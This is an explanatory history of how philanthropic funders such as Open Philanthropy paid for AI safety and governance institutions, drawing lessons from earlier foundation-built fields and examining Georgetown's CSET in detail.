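# How philanthropic funders built institutions to staff gaps in AI safety and governance

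## The funders, the field and what counts as a staffed gap

Since about 2015, a small group of philanthropic funders has paid for new jobs, training programmes and research centres that deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When they began, universities, governments and companies employed very few people in this field, so the funders often had to find people to do the work as well as pay for it.

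Policy analysis in Washington is one example. In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, with a $55 million grant from the funder Open Philanthropy (Campus Technology, *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*, 2019). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the research agency of the US intelligence services. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he explained that CSET would start with AI because "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He said policymakers had grown more interested over the previous four years and think tanks had trouble keeping up. As an official, he had made high-stakes decisions about new technologies, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted, because time was short or he could not reach the experts.

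A gap is a task that people judge necessary for handling AI risk but that few or no people have a paid job doing. Funders who want to close gaps mostly do field building, which means spending money to increase the number, skill and organisation of the people working on a subject, rather than just buying one piece of work.

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* defines as designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave in a beneficial way. AI governance concerns the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements under which people build and use AI. This division roughly follows *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, in which Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, separated misalignment risks (will AI systems reliably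 do what people want?) from strategic risks (how will influential actors react to the rise of advanced AI?).

### The field around 2015

Both fields were tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two places: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which worked mainly on long-run strategy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a narrow technical agenda. Spending was about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These totals cover only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, so they leave out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on verification. The figures for companies rest on a loose guess of $300,000 per researcher. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows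 at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind probably came second, with three to four full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time workers count as one).

The money came from a handful of donors. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). FLI issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications to do work that the funder describes. It chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this so that FLI could fund more of the proposals. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described FLI's call as "the first formal RFP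 in this field". The investor Peter Thiel also gave to AI safety in these years but apparently stopped after 2015, according to the wiki chronology *Timeline of AI safety*.

In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported two grants to her research project, $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI. Together they paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

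Governance lagged behind technical work. In 2016, total spending doubled, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%, and a Yale group on the global politics of AI worked mostly for little or no pay. AI Impacts suggested this was probably because the path to becoming a strategy or policy specialist is harder to specify, and so to improve, than the path into technical research. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made the same point in a podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, and published it alongside a career guide by Brundage, then a research fellow at FHI.

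### The funders and how they decide

Open Philanthropy began as a project that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that they chose this over hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. They intended from the start that other donors should be able to use the project's research. It was first called GiveWell Labs, according to Coefficient Giving's blog archive, and then Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving (2025) tied the change to its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures, which still supplies most of the money.

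Coefficient Giving chooses causes before it chooses grants. It judges a cause by how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply (importance), how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts (neglectedness), and how much difference extra money would make (tractability). Staff who specialise in a cause look for grants within it. In 2016 an investigator wrote a recommendation, and Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, approved it, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Senior leaders now give formal approval but often defer to the specialists, and experienced staff can approve some grants themselves.

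AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on qualitative judgement. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes grantmakers who combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, and who use rough calculations only for smaller questions, such as how many people would attend a conference. They also practise active grantmaking, which means thinking of an organisation that should exist and looking for someone to run it.

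Three other funders recur in the field's history, and each works differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its grant rounds, which use a method called the S-process, several recommenders each estimate how much good a further dollar to each applicant would do. Software combines their estimates into a proposed split, which the recommenders discuss and revise. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. It takes applications from individuals, independent researchers and new projects for small grants, roughly $5,000 to $200,000. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, chiefly advises wealthy donors. It designs a giving strategy for each and recommends grants, and it also runs its own funds. Open Philanthropy,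 the largest funder, gave Longview early operating support, so the two are not wholly separate.

### Hits-based giving

Early on, in 2016, Open Philanthropy declared itself open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided that the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates it with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (1 × 500 and 0.1 × 5,000), so the funder counts them as equally promising. In practice it slightly favours safer grants, because it suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

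Open Philanthropy said it would accept roughly a 90% chance that a grant would have no impact if the potential benefit was large enough. Some readers took this as a forecast. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a forum post from December 2016, described a framework in which 90% of grants have no impact, and proposed a project on it. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as forecast, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

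The reasoning suits a portfolio better than it suits any particular gap. Ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and 22 have about a 90% chance. But a funder who makes one such grant to create the only centre on a subject has a 90% chance of leaving that gap open. If the funder needs that particular gap filled, it has to back several attempts or choose a safer one, and recognise failure soon enough to try again. Recognising failure is difficult. Coefficient Giving lists its research funding for gene drives against malaria among the bets that have fallen short of its hopes, yet the research has advanced the science and may still save lives.

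### From a gap to a working institution

Several steps separate a complaint like Matheny's from an institution that addresses it. Someone names the gap, and a funder agrees that it exists. Someone, often the funder, finds a leader and a host such as a university. The funder commits money, the leader hires, and eventually employers or governments use the work. An attempt can stall at any step.

Even naming a gap precisely enough to act on is hard. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back the early AI work. The funder therefore paid for training programmes and young research centres and left them free to explore.

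Gaps do not reach a funder's list in an orderly way. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by March 2015, but it moved the cause further up its list only after spending a large amount of staff time on the chance to support FLI's call and then making the grant. By 2016 it had mapped the relevant researchers, funders and institutions, and in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause highly neglected in important respects.

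Funders decline to fill some gaps and are slow to fill others. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the organisation took that name, admits that Good Ventures opts out of some opportunities its advisers consider outstanding, and mentions certain conservative groups working on AI policy as a poor fit. It also admits that the organisation was slow to expand technical safety funding when better AI models made that research more productive.

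A staff shortage at a funder can have the same effect as a refusal. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. He has an interest in recruiting grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but its article reports the same complaint from other major funders.

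Finding a leader can take more work than judging a proposal. Berger writes that many of the organisation's best grants began with nothing to fund. Staff had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate the organisation before they could make a grant, which turned out to be far above their usual standard. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and started a new organisation with seed funding. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower funding decision would probably have lost them, which is plausible but can't be checked. The choice of host also matters when an institution needs a reputation quickly. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* stresses the university's standing among Washington policymakers when it explains why CSET's founders chose it over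 other leading universities.

Months can pass between a funder committing money and anyone starting work. AI Impacts assumed that FLI grantees spent none of their 2015 awards that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money usually takes several months to pass through a university's administration. Hiring adds more delay. AI Impacts warned in 2017 that new centres, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would hold down total spending if they recruited slowly.

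An institution's work can also go largely unused even when it hires well. After COVID-19, Open Philanthropy paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness. The advocacy gained early momentum, but legislators never authorised most of the proposed funding.

### Signs that a gap is staffed

A funder that announces a programme has committed little besides money. CSET had its full $55 million, which Good Ventures records as a five-year grant, but Matheny was still advertising "a large number of open positions" in the interview where he described the shortage of analysts. A gap is staffed when qualified people work on it full time in posts they can expect to last. By that standard, the part-time researcher at AI Impacts, who had pay until September 2016, had made a start on a gap but had not staffed it. The first cohort of MATS, now a large training programme in AI safety research, had also only made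 a start, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

Filled posts are the easiest sign of a staffed gap to check, but a headcount on a single day can mislead. DeepMind had three or four safety researchers in 2016. Most of them arrived at the very end of the year, so they did little of that year's work. Several key researchers had left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, so filling posts at the companies left vacancies at the nonprofits. Because the companies paid more, measured spending on AI safety rose by more than the amount of research did.

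It takes years to learn whether staff will stay, and a departure can help or hurt the field. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had long worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving, left in 2025. Berger took it as a good sign that organisations such as METR and Forethought could now house this kind of research. But he also saw a growing need for people inside Coefficient Giving who could turn the research into funding plans, so the departures may have opened a smaller gap there.

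Use of the work is closer to what the funders want. CSET could point to Matheny's testimony before the House Budget Committee on American advantages in AI, and to Will Hunt, a research analyst who took leave to advise the US Department of Commerce. Hunt's absence also left CSET one analyst short. Governments later hired hundreds of people for their AI safety institutes, and 80,000 Hours says many had built their experience in grant-supported fellowships or research programmes. It gives no count, so the size of that contribution is uncertain.

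The last sign is that someone pays again after seeing results. Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed the FLI projects after a year and a half, asking which of them its money had been responsible for and what those had achieved. A new agreement in August 2021 took CSET's funding above $100 million over five years, according to a notice cited in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Renewal by the original funder mainly shows that the funder is still satisfied. Money from a second source is better evidence that the posts will last, and many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want to get less than half of their income from any one funder. The academics whom FLI supported in 2015 had no second source in sight. AI Impacts foresaw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when those academics' grants and FHI's academic funding would both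 end.

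## What earlier fields built by foundations had shown

Foundations had tried to create new fields long before anyone did so for AI risk, and Open Philanthropy studied how those attempts had gone. Its *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists histories it commissioned on subjects including nuclear nonproliferation, the campaign for marriage equality and the founding of two think tanks. The study closest to AI, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), came from its own staff. It described eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, the neoliberal movement, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Muehlhauser chose them mainly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and because he could find useful sources on them. He expected the organisation to apply the lessons to AI first.

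He worked mostly from published histories, and read or skimmed more than 50 books. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. For the conservative legal movement, he limited himself to under ten hours and relied on one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which he thought unusually impressive. He warned that the shorter cases were even more likely than bioethics to contain mistakes. Many bioethics funders were still alive, but he did not interview them, so he learned little about whether they had sought out projects or waited for applications.

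### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they took to mean, roughly, treating patients competently and professionally. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full time and called themselves bioethicists. By the time government commissions and courts took them up in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had done enough work to be seen as the experts, and they shaped important early laws and rulings.

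Philanthropists paid for much of the early growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started what became the leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early hires wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the field's most influential texts. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders, including the National Endowment for the Humanities, gave $10–20 million in total from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

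The effect on medical schools was large. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but in 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, so the schools taught from the bioethicists' book. Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3% of the larger hospitals had an ethics committee. After a presidential commission urged hospitals to set them up, the share reached 60% by 1985.

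Money alone probably would not have done this. Baker, whose *Before Bioethics* (2013) Muehlhauser quotes at length, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies and kept their authority. The Dutch medical association, for instance, negotiated euthanasia practice directly with the legal authorities. The American Medical Association, by contrast, left ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience from 1903 through the 1970s, so officials who wanted an authoritative view had to look elsewhere. Muehlhauser thought the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he couldn't be sure. He also thought those funders had been lucky that ordinary grants led to so much. People still dispute whether the change was good for medicine.

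### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. In accident law, for example, it suggests that people should have to take a precaution only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The approach began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and the law professor Henry Manne did much to spread it. He learned by trial and error to raise money from conservative and libertarian patrons, according to a review on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). One early failure was a joint committee through which he hoped to reshape legal analysis. Gindis and Medema (2022) found that it was short-lived and had negligible direct influence, but that he used its lessons in his later work.

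His next attempt, in 1971, was a three-and-a-half-week microeconomics course for 25 law professors. By his own count in Manne (1993), close to 600 professors had completed it. In 1974 he founded a centre at the University of Miami, and the John M. Olin Foundation gave it $100,000, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. Two years later he offered the course to federal judges. Butler (1999), in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, recounts that Manne knew no federal judges at the time. He invited all of them, offered to pay their expenses at a Florida resort, and promised places to whoever applied first, partly to avoid accusations of picking judges to suit his donors. He hoped for 25 judges and got 19. From the second year the course had more applicants than places.

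The Olin Foundation learned about the subject from Manne and was then its largest funder for decades. In the early 1980s it began funding programmes and centres at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. Eight more universities, including Stanford and Columbia, got Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for a presence at most of the country's leading law schools.

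As evidence of Manne's success, Muehlhauser, drawing on Teles, reports that 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars by 1990. He also reports that 16 of 33 Olin fellows, economics students whom the programme supported through law school, had found academic posts by then. Butler independently reports that about 40% of federal judges then sitting had attended. He ran the centre from 1989 to 1991 and an Olin fellowship had paid for his law degree, so he is not neutral, but he had reason to know the numbers. Manne counted more than 400 judges who had attended by 1993.

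*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the seminars changed how judges ruled, which attendance figures cannot show. It compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of other judges on the same court in the same year. Because the course took applicants in order and courts assign cases almost at random, a change after attendance is unlikely to reflect only a judge's changing views or a different mix of cases. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, especially on labour and the environment, and gave harsher criminal sentences. The comparison cannot completely rule out that judges chose when to attend for reasons connected with these changes. Even so, it is much better evidence than Muehlhauser had in 2017 that a few weeks of teaching can change how officials use their power.

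The evidence for the fellowships is weaker, because students who already wanted to combine law and economics were good candidates for academic jobs. The Olin Foundation made the same kind of claim about a separate fellowship at Yale Law School, where 61 former fellows had become law professors by 2000. Teles suggested that some of this apparent success came from putting the Olin name on students who would have done well anyway. A former fellow, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thought Teles had understated the point, because Yale gave only need-based aid and the Olin money replaced what the school would otherwise have paid.

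Harvard's fellowship seems to have offered more. In Harvard Law School's alumni article *At HLS there's a method for producing future law professors*, Lisa Bernstein, a professor at Chicago, says she would not have got a teaching job without the paper she wrote as a fellow. This is one satisfied graduate's account.

*The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (2016) examined another programme, a fellowship for aspiring law professors that Olin and the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network, started in 1997. Fellows did well on the job market, but they were so accomplished when chosen that many would probably have found posts anyway, though perhaps less prestigious ones.

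Olin also had little control over how the elite law schools used its money. As law and economics entered the mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate the field, and it grew more mathematical and less accessible to other lawyers. A funder can successfully build a field that then moves away from the views the funder hoped to spread.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the eight fields grew very slowly, although philanthropists kept them going. Cryonics preserves people at low temperature when medicine can no longer save them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and the mid-2010s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by bonding atoms together precisely. Its founder, Eric Drexler, had little part in the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative,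 which favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. They won a lot of media attention, which irritated cryobiologists and chemists, some of whom wrongly believed that large grants had come with it. The advocates were also dismissive of these established scientists, who were best placed to join them or help them win research money.

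According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist and so possibly a biased source, cryobiologists then changed their societies' bylaws to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They also asked California's funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

Muehlhauser himself raised a simpler explanation, that both fields may have stayed small because most scientists doubted that their central claims were feasible. He was very uncertain whether publicity and hostility had made much difference. The two cases are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the same doubts would also make scientists resent the publicity. Still, a funder of AI safety had practical reasons to heed the warning in 2017. The field needed recruits from machine learning and computer science, and being polite to them took little effort.

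### Funders and outside events

The study's main practical finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often worked. The methods include workshops, conferences, courses, fellowships, professorships, centres and requests for proposals for an academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy movement. In American geriatrics, a typical case, the John A. Hartford Foundation had by 2012 made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research, centres and curricula, and had worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams. Some of the grants disappointed. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation's money, but he found it harder to judge whether that money had been well spent.

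His other main finding was that fields grow in very different ways, and that the roles of deliberate effort and outside events vary widely. In several of his cases, outside events contributed a great deal. Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government, started with a meeting of 26 scholars in 1938. Friedrich Hayek, the economist who became its chief strategist, urged its funders to cultivate academics and other intellectuals over the long term rather than chase quick political wins. The movement's big victories began only in the 1970s, after high inflation, stagnant growth and the collapse of the international monetary system had persuaded many people that the rival Keynesian school had failed. By then the neoliberals had a worked-out alternative and supporters in universities and government.

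Funders' plans played an even smaller part in the growth of environmentalism. The share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems needing more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave critical early money to almost every environmental organisation founded in those years, but the largest groups came to depend mostly on individuals and small donors.

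Manne credited the sudden growth of law and economics to four events, only one of which was his seminar for professors. The other three were scholarly: Ronald Coase's revival of a journal and his article "The Problem of Social Cost", Richard Posner's textbook, and Guido Calabresi's book on accident law. He also thought an earlier generation of legal scholars had made law schools receptive to social science.

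A funder can't control when a recession or scandal happens, but it can pay people to prepare for one. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, draws a similar conclusion from Teles's book, arguing that lasting legal change requires trained advocates and judges as well as public demand for reform. Because change requires both, it is hard to assign credit afterwards. If the demand would have arisen anyway, the funder's contribution is what the trained people did that people recruited at short notice could not have done.

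### How far the cases transfer

Successes are overrepresented among the eight cases. Muehlhauser began his search with Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, including case studies linked from a page titled "Philanthropy's Success Stories", and he favoured fields with good written histories. Failed fields attract fewer historians. He had no count of the fellowships and centres that failed, so his statement that the obvious methods "often work" is not a success rate.

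Donors to the conservative legal movement backed failures as well as successes such as law and economics. They paid for public-interest law firms that each served one region of the country. These firms grew close to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this strategy in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and many donors moved their money to organisations built around issues and ideas. Two law firms founded on the new model, in 1989 and 1991, won important Supreme Court cases on a scale that none of the earlier firms had come close to. Teles concluded that funders do best when they back a variety of projects and learn from the results. He also concluded that copying the movement's organisations would be a serious mistake, because they were responses to problems particular to their time.

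Neoliberalism also had rich natural backers. Large companies and wealthy people could expect to benefit from its policies and paid to spread them, which Muehlhauser suspected was the biggest single reason for its success. AI safety has no such constituency. Strict rules on AI would cost developers money, so AI governance is closer to environmentalism, which often obstructed business. Environmentalism made up for this with mass membership, and the Sierra Club alone grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. In 2017, AI safety had a handful of donors and no comparable membership. Bioethics is a more encouraging comparison because a few foundations were enough to start it, but they were paying for work that doctors had declined to do, whereas AI companies had already begun hiring their own safety researchers.

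The cases also took very different lengths of time. Bioethics had a staffed institute within three years of the Kennedy grant and was part of most medical curricula within about thirteen. Neoliberals took about four decades to gain power, which is too slow for a funder who thinks dangerous AI systems might arrive within ten or twenty years.

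## Founding a new centre: CSET at Georgetown

Nearly half a century after the Kennedy Foundation funded its bioethics institute at Georgetown University, Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) there. Planning sessions began in 2018, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Open Philanthropy made the grant in January 2019, and *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced it on 28 February. Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2017 study of early field growth, investigated this grant and the two that followed it.

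### The gap Open Philanthropy named

In its published reasons for recommending the $55 million grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected people to demand government action more often if AI research kept progressing quickly. Officials would then make large decisions about funding and regulation, and the effects would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted policymakers to have well-informed advisers over the long run.

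Open Philanthropy also thought that many people in national security and foreign policy were wrong to focus on having better technology than rival states and to treat that as the same thing as security. Richard Danzig, who had once been the US Navy's civilian head, takes the same view in *Technology Roulette*, a report he wrote for a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Better technology doesn't prevent accidents or protect a country from what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise in a whole system but can't be found in any single part. His example is the First World War, which he describes as an emergent consequence of how states adapted to new technology. With AI, Open Philanthropy feared arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits.

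The grant therefore had to address two gaps, because government had too few advisers who understood AI and the officials they would advise paid too little attention to accidents and arms races. A think tank could supply excellent technical advice on how to stay ahead of rivals and still leave officials paying too little attention to those risks.

Open Philanthropy published little evidence for either gap. It did not count the analysts already working on AI policy, and it had paid for outreach about Danzig's report. It still doubted that it would soon get a better opportunity to close a gap it ranked among the most serious in the field. The grant was large compared with its others, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. Even so, Open Philanthropy's yearly giving on AI remained smaller than its giving on global health or scientific research.

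### A leader, a host and a team

Much of the case for the grant rested on Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy spoke confidentially with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018, and according to Georgetown University he had co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 strategy for AI research. Open Philanthropy also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum. He had worked for many years in global health and had co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes animal products made without animals. Open Philanthropy thought Matheny combined this outlook with national security credentials "to a unique degree".

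Matheny said Georgetown's students, faculty and alumni had attracted him, because many of the alumni worked directly on policy. CSET also recruited people with ties to the university. Ben Buchanan, who became a faculty fellow, already taught at its School of Foreign Service, and William Hannas, the lead analyst, had once taught Chinese there.

A university host can also leave researchers exposed to legal costs. Anna Puglisi, a former senior fellow at CSET, told a House committee in September 2024 that the Chinese genomics company BGI had threatened her with a libel claim over a report she wrote at the centre. Georgetown at first refused to cover her legal costs, according to Wikipedia's article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Researchers who expect to face such threats alone have a reason to choose safer subjects.

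Most of the founding team came from government. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had managed programmes at the intelligence research agency that Matheny later ran, and had been chief analytics officer in the Department of Homeland Security. Hannas had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Buchanan studied cybersecurity and statecraft. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had been a consultant to government executives.

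Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Of the seven people Open Philanthropy described, she was the only one whose recent work had been mainly on AI policy. The others gave CSET credibility with security officials, its main audience, and brought an interest in China, intelligence and cybersecurity.

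CSET set itself three main goals. It would assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries that concerned American policymakers. It would offer practical policy options in reports and briefings. And it would prepare staff, students and faculty for important jobs in policy. Its original mission statement described the last goal more grandly, saying CSET would "prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats". The statement is preserved in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations.

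Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with its reasons for funding CSET, whose staff read the text before it appeared. Open Philanthropy thought the work could easily be premature, because people understood the risks of advanced AI poorly and any advice on them might be useless. It worried that CSET would draw attention to AI as a security matter and so provoke regulation too early. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It also expected unforeseen difficulties, as with any new organisation.

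### Growth and Matheny's departure

CSET hired quickly. It started with two people, according to CSET (2023), and had more than 50 full-time staff when it announced a larger grant agreement. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates that announcement to 25 August 2021. By then the staff had produced more than 120 reports. Over 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants, according to *CSET Receives 42 Million Grant Set to Self Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. The Kennedy Foundation's institute had grown to 20 full-time scholars in about the same length of time.

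Matheny left for the White House in 2021, between two grants to CSET. When Open Philanthropy gave the centre a further $8 million in January, it still described him as the leader. By the time the larger grant was announced in August, Murdick was director.

Whatever reconsidering Open Philanthropy did, it raised its funding for CSET from $11 million a year under the original grant to about $13 million a year for three years under the new one. In its short notice of the new grant, Open Philanthropy did not assess CSET's results or say who now led the centre.

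The original worry was reasonable in 2019, when losing Matheny would have left a handful of people without the person who had recruited them. Two years later CSET had a full staff, and his successor came from the founding team and had worked at the same intelligence agency as Matheny. Matheny had also left for the kind of post CSET was supposed to prepare people for. A funder that depends on one founder may be most exposed in the first year or two, although a single case can't establish that.

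Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant "was basically a risk" and that the new money was a validation. He had an obvious interest in seeing it that way, but the original grant still had more than two years to run, so Open Philanthropy could have waited for more evidence before committing more money.

The published figures for the renewal differ. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, which took its total to more than $100 million, while Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $38.92 million. The three grants from Open Philanthropy were:

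| Date | Amount | Stated term | Director at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Matheny |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | None given | Matheny |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | Murdick |
| Total | $101,920,000 | | |

These grants add up to CSET's "more than $100 million" without other donors. The original $55 million and the later $42 million come to only $97 million, so CSET's total must also include the January 2021 grant or money from elsewhere. Neither organisation's announcement explained the difference of about $3 million between the two figures for August, though CSET may have counted other money under the same university agreement. CSET put "over five years" in the title of its announcement, but the text covers a longer period, from 2019 to 2025.

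CSET valued the terms of the money as well as the amount. Murdick said that most think tanks assign their researchers short projects with fixed products, whereas Open Philanthropy's support let his staff choose the most important topics and keep working on them.

### An agenda wider than AI risk

CSET planned to study only AI and advanced computing for its first two years, though Matheny had said from the beginning that it would later take up other topics. By 2023 it had five lines of research: the safety and testing of AI systems, their use by governments, competition between countries, the AI workforce, and how countries such as China acquire technology. It also had a project on cybersecurity and a group on biological risk. In 2024 CSET counted nine research areas, and its subjects included vaccine manufacturing, commercial space companies, high-school cybersecurity competitions and the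 market for semiconductor workers.

CSET's method connected these subjects more closely than their titles suggest. CSET employs data scientists, software engineers and translators alongside its policy analysts, and keeps nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, according to its *Who We Are* page. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, mostly Chinese, and published 192 of them. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study of military AI in China for which researchers went through nearly 3,000 contract awards to see which companies were selling to the Chinese armed forces. Few think tanks could do this without several years of guaranteed money, because they would have to spend a great deal on datasets and translators before publishing a report.

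Some of CSET's work addressed accidents and arms races directly. It published a five-part series on the technical problems of AI safety, a brief on what happens when widely used AI systems malfunction, and a paper on how governments can credibly signal their intentions about AI. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase proposed a scheme for recording and classifying harms that AI systems cause. CSET also funded technical research itself, through a grant programme worth several million dollars that Toner ran. One grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test in 2024 in which the British government could examine a model from the AI company Anthropic without either side giving up confidential information.

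Other CSET work fitted the outlook Open Philanthropy had criticised. CSET had a research line called Compete, and in April 2025 held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Its governance team testified to Congress that year on protecting American advantages over China, a subject similar to that of Matheny's testimony.

The reason is probably how CSET chooses its subjects. CSET's *Funding Policy* explains that the centre's agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from topics its own staff propose. Officials who care most about staying ahead of China will ask about that, and CSET has to answer if it wants them to keep reading. Open Philanthropy had accepted this to some extent, since CSET's first goal was to watch countries of interest to American policymakers.

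On this evidence, CSET filled a wider gap than the one in work on accidents and arms races. It gave Washington a large staff who understood AI and could explain it to officials, addressing the shortage Matheny had described. The staff spent part of their time on the narrower gap. It is much harder to tell whether security officials now think differently about technological superiority, and CSET's published figures on reports and briefings don't measure this.

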